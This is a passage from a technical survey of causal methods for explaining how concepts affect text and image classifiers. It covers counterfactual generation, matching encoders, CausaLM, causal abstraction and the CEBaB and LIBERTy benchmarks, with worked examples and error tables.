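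An auditor can trust the raw contrast when she assigns the concepts at random. Suppose she writes messages to the clinic, flipping one coin to decide whether each message mentions a cough and another to decide whether it mentions a sore throat. Sore throats are then equally common with and without a cough, so the raw contrast for cough equals its direct effect. But her coin flips have replaced the patients' data-generating process with one that has no arrows between the symptoms, so her experiment can't show what a cough does to a real patient's throat.

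In hiring, whether an audit finds an effect can depend on which of the two effects it measures. Suppose a model ignores names and adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for each year of experience, and the women who apply have on average two years less experience than the men. The audit correctly finds that the name has no effect, but women score 0.04 lower on average. If they have less experience because they took time off to raise children, much of this gap may be part of the total effect of gender. If the employer advertised among recent graduates of a women's college, the gap reflects who applied. The audit can't distinguish these cases, but an employer who only wants to know whether the model treats résumés that differ only in the name alike doesn't need to distinguish them.

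A name also differs from a race or a gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varies only the applicant's full name, using 320 first names, 40 from each of eight groups. Its race and gender labels are shorthand for what the names signal. Using many first names per group helps average out the peculiarities of any one name, but it doesn't remove associations that the names in a group share, such as social class.

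A résumé with no name isn't a neutral baseline either. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. When the applicant was underqualified, one Gemini model scored the résumés with male and female names lower than the nameless copy. When the applicant was well qualified, one Claude model scored both named résumés higher. The models may have been responding to the missing name, which is unusual in itself, rather than to gender.

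Names suit this design because almost any name can appear on almost any résumé. Randomising age and experience separately would produce impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the job, which Frye and colleagues object to. The average effect also depends on the templates. If a model's score were 0.2 + 0.4 × C × S, mentioning a cough would raise the score only in messages that also mention a sore throat. The average direct effect of mentioning a cough would be 0.20 if half the messages mentioned a sore throat and 0.04 if a tenth did.

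### Using only the direct causes of the prediction

An analyst who has a table of features and predictions but can't run the model can't use any of these experiments. Li and colleagues designed their explanatory causal effect for data of this kind. For a feature Xᵢ that is either present or absent, and a positive prediction y, it is

P(y | do(Xᵢ = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(y | do(Xᵢ = 0), do(X′ = x′))

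where X′ stands for all the other features. This is a direct effect, so it involves no arrows between features. They prove that the analyst can replace the interventions with ordinary observed proportions, comparing cases that agree on the prediction's other direct causes. A feature that is not a direct cause gets zero.

She therefore needs to know only which features affect the prediction directly. Data alone often can't establish which way an arrow points, but any arrow between a feature and the prediction must point to the prediction, because the prediction comes last and causes none of the features. If a feature remains associated with the prediction whatever else the analyst holds fixed, it must be a direct cause. Searching for these features also takes much less computation than searching for a full graph, and works with thousands of variables. Applied to the clinic's archive, the method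 gives the correct direct effects.

Li and colleagues state that the average total effect still requires the complete graph. The method also assumes causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. It further assumes that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from coincidence. This second assumption is called faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations.

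Causal sufficiency is hard to defend for text, because a text can always contain something that nobody thought to record. This problem is less likely with a table-based model, which has a fixed list of inputs. In the clinic where an infection makes people cough and write tersely, an analyst with no record of writing style would again estimate the cough's effect as +0.3 instead of −0.1. The method would fail even if writing style were recorded, because it would have to compare coughers with non-coughers who write in the same style, and those messages don't exist.

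The assumption about independence can also fail. In the earlier model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present, neither feature alone is associated with the output, so a search that tests features one at a time would miss both. Li and colleagues partly address this by also searching for combinations of features.

An analyst who can run the model has less reason to accept these assumptions, because she can change the feature and measure its direct effect, much as Janzing and colleagues recommend. The observed data do have the advantage of containing only combinations of features that really occurred.

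### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a network's weights already have a complete and correct causal graph, the network itself, because every activation is a known function of earlier ones. Geiger and colleagues observe that this account of the model is complete but incomprehensible to people, and they want to know when a simple algorithm with named variables summarizes the network faithfully. This relationship is called causal abstraction.

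Their running example is a task with four shapes, in which the answer is "true" if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on one set of shapes and copy in some of the activations from a run on another set. If those activations represent "the first pair matches", the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would if researchers made the same change to that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which this happens.

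Someone has to propose the algorithm, which is itself a causal graph, and specify which part of the network corresponds to each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable. The usual solution is an alignment, which assigns each variable its own part of the network, often after transforming the activations.

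The choice of transformation turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text,
- no layer loses information about the input,
- every layer can produce every output,
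- the algorithm fits into the network's layers, and
- the network solves the task.

In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, alignment succeeded even for networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With a sufficiently complex transformation, alignment accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. Linear transformations came close to this only on trained models. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about a model from causal abstraction without assuming something about how the model encodes information, and that there is no principled way to choose that assumption.

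*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes how serious a problem it is. Almost any network may implement almost any algorithm in a minimal sense, but a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. A contrived alignment is unlikely to pass that test, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. This seems a reasonable answer, although it means that high accuracy on the inputs used to find the alignment is weak evidence by itself.

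A proposed graph of a model's internals is easier to test than a doctor's graph of symptoms, because researchers can intervene on the network as often as they like. But it shows how an internal representation affects the output and does not show what else a cough would have changed in the patient. When Geiger and colleagues apply their theory to the effect of food quality on a model's rating of restaurant reviews, they put the real-world concepts and the network into a single causal model before reducing it to an arrow from food to rating. The weights supply the network's part of that model, but the rest has to come from knowledge about restaurants.

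### When the requirement holds

An analyst who can run the model needs causal knowledge about the concepts if all of the following are true:

- She wants the total effect.
- The concept affects something else that the text expresses, including its style.
- The model responds to that other thing, and the resulting changes don't happen to cancel out.
- She has no experiment that sets the concept in the world and shows what else changes.

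She can query the model to check how it responds. If it ignores everything that a cough could plausibly change, the total and direct effects are equal and she can stop. She can't use queries to check whether the cough affects anything else. Assuming that it doesn't is also a causal claim, because it amounts to a graph in which the cough's only arrow goes to the text.

Researchers would not need a causal graph if they could assign coughs to patients at random. They could run the model on the messages the patients then wrote and compare its average output for patients with and without a cough. A trial of a cough medicine comes close to this, provided that the medicine affects the messages only by stopping the cough.

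An analyst who has only an archive and can't run the model needs to make assumptions even to estimate a direct effect. She has to assume that no unrecorded feature of the texts both accompanies the concept and influences the prediction. She also needs texts in which the concept varies while the model's other inputs stay the same.

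## How a causal graph is used to estimate a concept's effect

A causal graph shows which concepts to hold fixed and which to let vary, but an analyst still needs a way to do this with actual texts. Gat and colleagues propose either having a language model write the message that the patient never sent or searching the archive for a message to stand in for it. Other researchers alter the model's representation of the text, train a second model to predict the missing answer, or write out a full causal model of the concepts.

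### Writing the missing message

For the patient with the severe cough, an analyst estimates the total effect by adjusting only for loss of taste. Estimating the direct effect requires adjusting for the sore throat as well.

The adjustment set then goes into the prompt as the list of concepts the language model should keep fixed. In the two rewrites that Gat and colleagues print for the direct effect, GPT-4 changed the sentences about the cough and repeated the rest of the message word for word. For the total effect, the prompt allowed the throat symptoms to change. In one rewrite, the throat is only slightly sore and hardly hurts. In the other, the patient has a sore throat "despite the mildness of the cough", and swallowing is still a bit painful. Gat and colleagues consider this second rewrite to ignore the downstream change. It also adds a contrast that wasn't in the original message,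 and a classifier might respond to that.

The analyst then has to weight the rewrites correctly. In the clinic's archive, the model f = 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.4S gives a score of 0.9 to a patient with both a cough (C) and a sore throat (S). Suppose GPT-4 removes her cough twice, once keeping the sore throat and once dropping it. The two messages score 0.6 and 0.2, so their plain average is 0.40, a drop of 0.50. If coughing causes sore throats and nothing else links them, only 20% of people without a cough would have a sore throat. The weights should then be 0.2 and 0.8, as in the reweighting that Gat and colleagues suggest, which makes the average 0.28 and the drop 0.62. If an infection caused both symptoms, only the message that keeps the sore throat would be right, and the drop would be 0.30.

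The back-door rule works better for analyzing an archive than for editing text with a language model. Suppose the patient also mentions a rash that has nothing to do with her cough. Leaving the rash out of the adjustment set doesn't bias an estimate from an archive, because rashes are equally common with and without a cough. But if a language model drops the rash every time it weakens the cough, the estimate will include the effect of the rash. A safer prompt would tell the model to hold fixed everything that is not downstream of the cough. The graph can also be used to identify those variables, as long as it includes the rash.

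### Searching for a match

In matching, the analyst looks for a real text that already has the new value of the concept. To estimate how removing the cough would change the patient's score, the analyst picks the most comparable message that doesn't mention a cough and subtracts the patient's score from that message's score. The graph determines which features the two messages must share. If an infection causes both the cough and the sore throat, the match must also mention a sore throat. If the cough causes the sore throat, the analyst must not require the match to mention one, because the estimate would then be of the cough's direct effect.

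The simplest version, exact matching, picks at random among the candidates that share the patient's values for every adjustment concept. Gat and colleagues apply it to restaurant reviews, where the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise. In their graph, an unobserved state of the world causes all four concepts, which in turn affect both the text and the reviewer's star rating. To estimate the effect of service, the match must have the same values as the original review for food, ambiance and noise. It can differ in star rating, which is a collider because all four concepts affect it.

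Exact matching soon runs out of candidates, because nine adjustment concepts that are each present or absent have 512 combinations, and many of these may not occur in the archive. It also treats all candidates with the right values as equally good, although one may be a terse complaint and another a rambling anecdote.

Gat and colleagues therefore train an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that the best stand-ins for a text end up closest to it. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For the earlier review that praised the lobster and the decor but not the waiter, with service as the concept to change, the training uses four sets of examples:

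- **Counterfactuals** are versions of the same review with a friendly waiter. ChatGPT writes up to ten for each training review.
- **Matches** are other reviews that agree on food, ambiance and noise, such as the review of the pizza restaurant.
- **Misspecified counterfactuals** are edits that change the wrong concept, such as a version that drops the decor and keeps the rude waiter.
- **Misspecified matches** are other reviews that disagree on at least one adjustment concept, such as a complaint about bland food in a loud room.

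The encoder should rank them in this order. Without special training, it would probably rank a misspecified counterfactual above a match, because the misspecified counterfactual shares most of its words with the original. A misspecified counterfactual should instead rank third, below a match because it has the wrong concepts, and above a misspecified match because it keeps the writer's style.

The training enforces the ranking with a contrastive loss, a penalty that is small when the encoder places a text x closer to the examples in a preferred set than to those in another set:

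L = −log [ Σ₊ exp(s(x, x₊)/τ) / ( Σ₊ exp(s(x, x₊)/τ) + Σ₋ exp(s(x, x₋)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, x₊ runs over the preferred set, x₋ runs over the other set, and τ is a constant that Gat and colleagues set to 0.1. With one example in each set and similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.13 if the preferred example has the higher similarity and 2.13 if it has the lower. The full objective is the sum of six such losses.

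The causal graph determines how the sets are defined, including which concepts a match must share and which edits count as wrong. The first set keeps every concept except the treated one unchanged. That is correct for the restaurant reviews, where no concept affects another. For the patient's cough, an analyst who wants the total effect would have to add rewrites with a milder sore throat. Otherwise, training would bias the encoder towards messages that keep the sore throat, and the estimate would move towards the direct effect.

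ChatGPT's rewrites also help control for differences in style, such as length. Suppose a classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. Length is unrelated to the concepts in this graph, so it wouldn't bias an average effect over a very large archive. But in a small archive, the matches may happen to be longer than the originals, and the estimate will include some of the effect of length. A rewrite has roughly the same length and style as the original, so an encoder trained on rewrites learns to pick matches that are similar in both.

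### Averaging over several matches

The prediction for a single match partly reflects that match's peculiarities, so Gat and colleagues also average the predictions for the K closest matches. If each prediction has an independent error with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/K. In the clinic where coughing causes sore throats, a randomly chosen message without a cough scores 0.6 with probability 20% and 0.2 otherwise, so its score has a standard deviation of 0.16. The average of ten such scores has a standard deviation of 0.05.

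Errors that the matches share don't average out. If the errors of any two matches have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ]

With ρ = 0.3, averaging ten matches cuts the variance to 37% of its original value instead of 10%. The same applies to ten rewrites from one language model, which may all share that model's tendencies. In matching, a larger K also means accepting less similar texts.

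### The time each method takes

Gat and colleagues timed both approaches on texts of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Explaining one prediction took about 2.5 seconds with ChatGPT and 0.03 seconds with the trained encoder. T5, a much smaller language model they had trained on human-written edits, took 0.84 seconds. For 100 predictions, ChatGPT took about 245 seconds and the encoder took 0.27 seconds, making the encoder about 900 times faster. Averaging over ten counterfactuals raised ChatGPT's time to about 295 seconds but left the encoder's unchanged, because finding the ten closest texts takes no longer than finding one.

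The ratio for 100 predictions probably overstates the gap, because the encoder processed the texts together. ChatGPT's time is exactly 100 times its time for one prediction, as if the requests had been sent one after another. The figures also leave out the encoder's training, which requires ChatGPT's rewrites and must be done separately for each concept.

A 2.5-second wait is acceptable for a doctor with one patient, but at the measured speeds, an auditor with a million messages would wait about 28 days for ChatGPT and 45 minutes for the encoder. But the rewritten messages don't depend on the classifier, so an auditor comparing several classifiers has to generate them only once.

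### Training a representation to forget a concept

Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM in 2020, when they considered it too hard to generate realistic counterfactual texts. Their method alters the representation of the text inside the model. They worked with BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers on which a classifier can then be trained. Before training the classifier, they gave a copy of BERT some extra training with the loss

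L = L(masked words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ L(treated concept)

The first two terms are BERT's usual training tasks, predicting hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. The third rewards the copy for keeping information about a control concept. The last has a minus sign, so the copy is rewarded when a component meant to detect the treated concept fails, and λ sets the term's weight. For example, to estimate the effect of adjectives on a sentiment classifier, they hid all the adjectives in a review and an equal number of other words, and trained the copy so that the component couldn't distinguish the hidden adjectives from the other hidden words. The control task was to identify the parts of speech of the other words.

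To estimate the effect of gender on a classifier that labels moods, Feder and colleagues used a causal graph with race as the control concept. They swapped the two concepts to estimate the effect of race. Their graphs allow the two to be related without specifying how, because the researchers assume that one can change the treated concept without changing the others. The method therefore aims to estimate something close to a direct effect, so the graph can specify less than it would need to for a total effect.

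Forgetting one concept can conflict with remembering another. In the clinic's archive, a representation that keeps information about the sore throat lets anyone guess the cough correctly 80% of the time, so the copy can't fully forget the cough without losing some of that information. The balance between the two depends partly on λ, which the causal graph doesn't determine. Feder and colleagues provide a way to check the result without counterfactual texts, by testing how well the new representation still predicts each concept.

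The estimate compares the predictions of two models, one built on the original BERT and one on the altered copy. Feder and colleagues define the effect as the size of the difference between the two models' average predictions, but the formula they use to compute it averages the size of the difference for each text. If forgetting a concept raises the predictions for half of the texts by 0.2 and lowers the others by 0.2, the definition gives an effect of zero, while the formula gives a positive effect. The formula therefore detects a concept whose effects cancel out, but it also counts any random difference between the two models as an effect.

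### Training a proxy for the model

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* instead trains a second model, the proxy, to imitate the explained model on real texts and to predict what that model would do if a concept changed. The training data are pairs of texts that differ in one concept. To get the second text, either a person edits the first, or the researchers pick another text that has the new value for that concept and the same values for all the others. The proxy receives only the first text and is trained to reproduce the explained model's output for the second.

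In one version, a marker added to the text specifies which concept to change and its new value. In the other, the researchers reserve part of the proxy's internal activations for each concept and copy in the activations from any text that has the new value. Once trained, the proxy needs no counterfactual texts, but it must be retrained for every model an analyst wants to explain, which Gat and colleagues consider a major disadvantage.

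Here, the graph is used only to choose which pairs to compare. Requiring the two members of a pair to match on all other concepts is correct when the treated concept affects none of them. For the patient's cough, the same requirement would give only the direct effect.

### Writing out the causal model

None of these methods explicitly represents the relations between concepts. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine a causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concept values into an image, and the classifier to be explained. They tested the framework on photographs of celebrities, with StarGAN as the generator. One classifier predicted whether a person was young. In the causal graph for that classifier, being young affects whether a person has grey hair and whether they wear glasses.

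Their measure is the probability of sufficiency, which here means the chance that changing a concept would have changed the classifier's answer for a particular image. It counts changes of category, whereas the individual causal concept effect measures changes in the score. To compute it, they

1. use the concepts observed in the image to narrow down the noise values behind them,
2. set the concept to its new value and work out how likely each combination of downstream concepts would then be,
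3. generate an image for each combination and run the classifier on it, and
4. add up the probabilities of the combinations for which the answer changes.

In one example, the classifier correctly labels a woman as young, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it would have labelled her old if she had been old. It still labels her young when the generator makes her old without grey hair or glasses, but labels her old if she also has grey hair, glasses or both. The probability is therefore the chance that she would have at least one of them if she were old, which is 0.121 according to the full causal model.

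We can reconstruct part of this figure. The model assigns a probability to each way grey hair could depend on age and gender. People who never go grey make up 77.4%, men who go grey only when old 15.1%, people of either gender who go grey when old 7.1%, men who are always grey and women who go grey when old 0.3%, and people who are always grey 0.1%. This woman is young and isn't grey, which rules out the last group. Her chance of grey hair in old age is therefore (0.071 + 0.003)/0.999, or about 0.074. The remaining 0.047 comes from glasses without grey hair.

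The classifier contributes only four yes-or-no answers to the result. The rest depends on how often people in the data have grey hair and glasses. These people are celebrities, and according to the model, most of them would never go grey. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that an analyst could adjust the probabilities to match the general population, which would presumably raise the figure well above 0.121.

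### When only a weaker causal model is available

Exact answers about one image require a full set of structural equations, which must come from expert knowledge. Bjøru and colleagues show what an analyst can compute without the full set.

With only the graph and the data, she can allow for every way the concepts could depend on their causes. Grey hair has two causes with two values each, so it could depend on them in 16 ways. Many mixtures of these fit the data, and calculating the answer for all of them gives an interval. The earlier range of −0.70 to −0.60 for removing the patient's cough was such an interval.

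| Causal model of the concepts | One woman, if she were old | Young women without makeup, if they wore it |
|---|---|---|
| Full structural equations | 0.121 | 0.410 |
| Graph and data only | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.401 to 0.442 |
| Concepts treated as unrelated | 0 | 0.353 |

The second column gives the chance that the classifier changes its answer from young to old. The third gives the chance that an attractiveness classifier changes its answer to "attractive" for young women it had classified as unattractive. In both cases, the estimate that treats the concepts as unrelated falls below the interval. In the makeup example, that estimate leaves out makeup's effect on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

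The intervals are narrow here, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that they can run from 0 to 1 for someone with an unusual combination of concepts, and that two full models that both fit the data can then give opposite explanations. The calculation also assumes that the concepts have no unrecorded common causes.

An analyst can also use a causal Bayesian network, which consists of the graph and the probability of each concept given its direct causes. The network can estimate the average result of an intervention, but it can't use what was observed in a particular case. For the woman in the example, it draws new values for hair and glasses even though she is known to have neither. The result, 0.137, is close to the full model's 0.121, but it is an average over women like her.

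The generator adds errors that no causal model can correct. StarGAN represents age only as young or old, so when Bjøru and colleagues use it to change the hair of someone who is nearly old, it may also make the person look younger. A change in the classifier's output might then be due to age rather than hair. Bjøru and colleagues assume that this effect is negligible in their examples, and they checked the generated images only by eye.

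### Total effects and the choice of concepts

Bjøru and colleagues also argue that total effects are preferable because a direct effect depends on which other concepts the analyst has listed. If "young" is the only concept listed, all of its influence on the image is direct. Adding grey hair and glasses to the list makes some of that influence indirect, and if the list included every physical feature, the direct effect would be zero. The total effect would be the same in all three cases.

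This is a good argument against reporting a direct effect without saying what was held fixed. In the clinic where coughing causes sore throats, the cough's direct effect is 0.54 if the analyst lists only the cough and 0.30 if she also lists the sore throat. But an analyst who asks how the classifier responds to the words about a cough has a definite list in mind, and for her 0.30 is the right answer. The total effect stays the same across versions of the graph only if each version is correct.

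### What each method requires

| Method | What the graph determines | Concept labels | Access to the explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual generation | What the prompt holds fixed | None, apart from a few examples in some prompts | Ability to run it on new texts |
| Matching | What a match must share | Treated concept and adjustment concepts | Predictions for existing texts |
| CausaLM | What to forget and what to remember | Treated and control concepts | Its language model and training data |
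| Causal proxy model | What the paired texts must share | All concepts, or human edits | Predictions for the paired texts |
| Framework of Bjøru and colleagues | Which concepts change downstream | All concepts | Ability to run it on new images |

Only the last method uses structural equations, and it uses them only for exact answers about individual cases. The labels are becoming less of an obstacle, since Gat and colleagues found that their encoder worked about as well when ChatGPT supplied them.

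An analyst who has an archive of texts and predictions but can't run the model can only use matching or a proxy trained on pairs from the archive.

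## Tests of explanation methods against reference effects

The arguments for a causal graph explain how an estimate can go wrong, but not how large the errors are in practice or whether methods that use causal structure make fewer of them. To find out, researchers need cases in which they already know a concept's effect on a model. They usually get this reference effect by running the model on two texts that differ in one concept and subtracting one output from the other.

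### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built the benchmark CEBaB in 2022 from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite each review as if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and a review could be positive or negative about each, or not mention it. The resulting collection had 15,089 texts, and five crowdworkers gave each text an overall rating of one to five stars. Changing what a review said about the food from negative to positive raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise.

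Those are effects on human ratings. To measure the effect on a model, researchers subtract its prediction for the original review from its prediction for the edited one. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the edited review.

Each difference is a list with one number per star rating. Most of the published scores compare two lists by averaging three distances: the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the difference in the lists' lengths as vectors, and the cosine distance, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the true effect on a model with three classes is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3). An estimate half as large in the same direction has an error of 0.12, while one of the right size in the opposite direction has an error of 0.92. Because the cosine distance ignores size, the error can be misleadingly large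 when both effects are practically zero. If the true effect is (0.001, −0.001, 0) and the estimate is the reverse, the error is 0.67.

Abraham and colleagues tested the raw contrast, TCAV, CausaLM and three other methods: ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values for concepts; INLP, which erases concepts; and S-Learner, a regression that predicts the model's output from the concept values. Most of these methods did not beat the baseline, exact concept matching. Gat and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same results, that the baseline beat every other method. CausaLM was at a disadvantage because it can estimate only the effect of removing a concept.

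The simple baseline makes the adjustment that CEBaB's graph requires, because a match must agree with the original on the three unchanged concepts. But Abraham and colleagues list it as a method that doesn't control for confounding concepts, so their result favours causal adjustment more than their classification suggests.

### Generated counterfactuals and matches on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB again in 2023 to test their own methods. They averaged the errors over 24 concept changes and five sentiment models: three small models trained on the reviews and two versions of Llama 2 that were not trained on them.

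| Method | Error with one counterfactual or match | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the causal encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Exact concept matching | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
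| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Generated counterfactuals had by far the lowest errors. Among the matching methods, the encoder that Gat and colleagues trained using the causal graph did best, but only modestly better than methods that ignore the graph. Averaging over ten random reviews gave an error of 0.54, close to the causal encoder's 0.52 with one match. Much of the error therefore came from the peculiarities of individual reviews, which averaging reduces even without a causal graph.

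The causal encoder's main difficulty was a shortage of good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited reviews to the set it searched, its error fell to 0.09. They point out that nobody would have those reviews in practice.

Propensity matching did worse than choosing at random. It pairs reviews that have similar estimated probabilities of containing the new concept value. This works in medicine, where the probability of treatment depends on a patient's background, but whether the service was good is usually explicit in a review. The estimated probability of good service is then close to 0 for the original review and close to 1 for most candidates, so the method probably picks candidates in which the good service is hard to detect.

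CEBaB provides little evidence about whether an analyst needs to know the arrows between concepts, because its graph has none. On this benchmark, changing one concept and holding the others fixed is always correct, so an analyst doesn't need to know about mediators. The crowdworkers had instructions to keep everything else the same, so their edits measure a direct effect even if noise spoils the ambiance in a real restaurant.

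Gat and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a second benchmark, about speakers' positions on topics such as abortion and climate change, and found similar results. This adds less support than it otherwise would, because a language model wrote both the reference texts and the counterfactuals being tested.

### Texts from a known causal mechanism

Toker and colleagues created LIBERTy, which appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, to test methods where concepts do affect one another. They specified the whole data-generating process for three kinds of text:

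- interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence
- posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza
- personal statements by job applicants, from which it rates the applicant

Structural equations first produce the concept values. GPT-4o then writes a text of 300 to 350 words that expresses them, following a template that sets the outline and a persona that supplies a few personal details. The template and persona act as noise variables. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o to always choose the most probable next token, because random word choices would add noise that they could not hold constant.

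To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep all the noise, recompute everything downstream and have GPT-4o write the text again. For job applicants, the equation for education is

Education = 0.4 × (Race + Age group + Gender) + ε

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Take a Black woman of about 38, whose codes are 0 for race, 1 for age group and 0 for gender. If ε is 0.75, the sum is 1.15 and she has a bachelor's degree. Changing the gender to male raises the sum to 1.55, which rounds to a master's degree. The new degree enters the equations for work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates, so some of these may change too.

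In this graph, gender affects the applicant's quality only through education and the variables that education affects. An editor who changed "woman" to "man" but kept the same degree would therefore miss gender's effect on quality in these data.

The researchers tested eight explanation methods on five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 were trained on the benchmark's texts, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were not. They measured error the same way as on CEBaB and also measured order-faithfulness, which is the share of output classes for which a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes to a text has the larger effect. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

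| Method | Error, average | Order-faithfulness, average | Error, nurses | Error, diseases | Error, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Exact concept matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
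| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 | – |

LEACE looks worse in this comparison than it should because its averages cover only the disease data and the three trained models. On the same cases, generated counterfactuals had an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, close to LEACE's scores.

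The eighth method combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV and gives only an overall ranking of the concepts. It ordered about 41% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 84% for the label-trained encoder, 77% for exact concept matching and 62% for generated counterfactuals. ConceptSHAP's figure again covers only the three trained models.

### Why generated counterfactuals fell behind

Generated counterfactuals beat every matching method on CEBaB but lost to all of them on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the reference texts. The people who edited CEBaB's reviews changed as few words as possible, and language models do the same, especially with short and simple texts. On this account, CEBaB measures how well a model imitates a human editor, whereas LIBERTy measures whether the new text follows the mechanism that produced the dataset's texts. Matching has an advantage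 on LIBERTy because its candidates come from that mechanism.

This account fits well with Gat and colleagues' finding that their best generator was the small T5 model, which had learned from CEBaB's own human edits. But imitation doesn't fully explain the success on CEBaB, because a minimal edit is also the causally correct one when no concept affects another.

The disease data are harder to reconcile with the idea that generated texts fail because they leave out downstream changes. Only two of the seven symptoms in that graph, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, affect another symptom (both cause headaches). A minimal edit should therefore work better there than on the other data sets, where most concepts affect other concepts. But generation had its largest error on the disease data, 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the nurses and 0.52 for the applicants.

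The way faithfulness was measured may partly explain why generation does worst on the disease data. For Llama 3.1 on that data, generated counterfactuals had an order-faithfulness of 0.10. Guessing would score far higher, so ties or failed rewrites seem a more likely cause than misjudged effects. However, the disease data is still the worst case for generation when both untrained models are excluded.

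The comparison was also somewhat uneven because each matching method averaged the predictions for three texts, which helps considerably on CEBaB. If Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that wrote the counterfactuals, produced only one per text, matching had an advantage unrelated to causal structure. In an exception to the general result, generation had the lowest error of any method for GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the label-trained encoder.

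Every method is also subject to error because details of the text can change even when the template and persona are fixed. In one pair of interviews, a male nurse says he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the female version trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. The licence is the same in both, and no equation includes earlier training. GPT-4o wrote a different story when one item in its instructions changed. Such changes are by definition part of LIBERTy's data-generating process, so the reference effect is still exact. But nobody could predict them from the concepts, so even an analyst who knows every equation may be unable to get a perfect score.

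Thirteen annotators gave the counterfactuals an average of 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility. They could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% for job applicants. The lower figure matters because changing a concept that the text never expresses is unlikely to affect a model much.

### What happened when the prompt named the arrows

The most direct test of causal knowledge in LIBERTy compares four prompts for generating counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues ran it on the job applicant data with the three trained models.

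| Prompt | What it adds to the requested change | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | "Keep all other aspects unchanged," in effect | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | A list of all the concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | The confounders, which must not change | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | The confounders, which must not change, and the mediators, which may | 0.57 | 0.54 |

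The preprint describes the last prompt as the best and most causally informed, and uses it in all the other experiments. But in the preprint's own results, that prompt ranked third of four. Fix All did slightly better on both measures for each of the three models. The main results for generated counterfactuals therefore come from a slightly weaker prompt.

It is unclear what Fix All asked the language model to do. The description says it tells the model to keep all the other concepts fixed, but the printed prompt does almost the opposite. It lists the concepts and says that those causally linked to the changed one "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency", without specifying which ones are linked.

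If the description is right, an instruction suited to direct effects produced better estimates of total effects than one suited to total effects. If the printed prompt is right, Gemini did better when it inferred the arrows itself than when the researchers supplied them. In that case, the worst prompt was also the only one that instructed Gemini to change nothing else, which is some evidence that allowing downstream changes helps. The gaps are small under either reading and come from a single data set, so they are weak evidence. But neither reading supports the claim that naming each concept's causal role gives the best counterfactuals.

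Naming the mediators might not help, because knowing that gender affects education isn't enough to determine whether this applicant should gain a degree, lose one or stay as she is. Logical consistency doesn't require any change, since both men and women can have bachelor's degrees. The right answer depends on the number 0.4 in the equation and on the applicant's noise. An analyst who adjusts for confounders in an archive uses the graph to choose which comparisons to make and the archive to estimate the effect sizes, but the prompt gives Gemini only the graph, without the archive.

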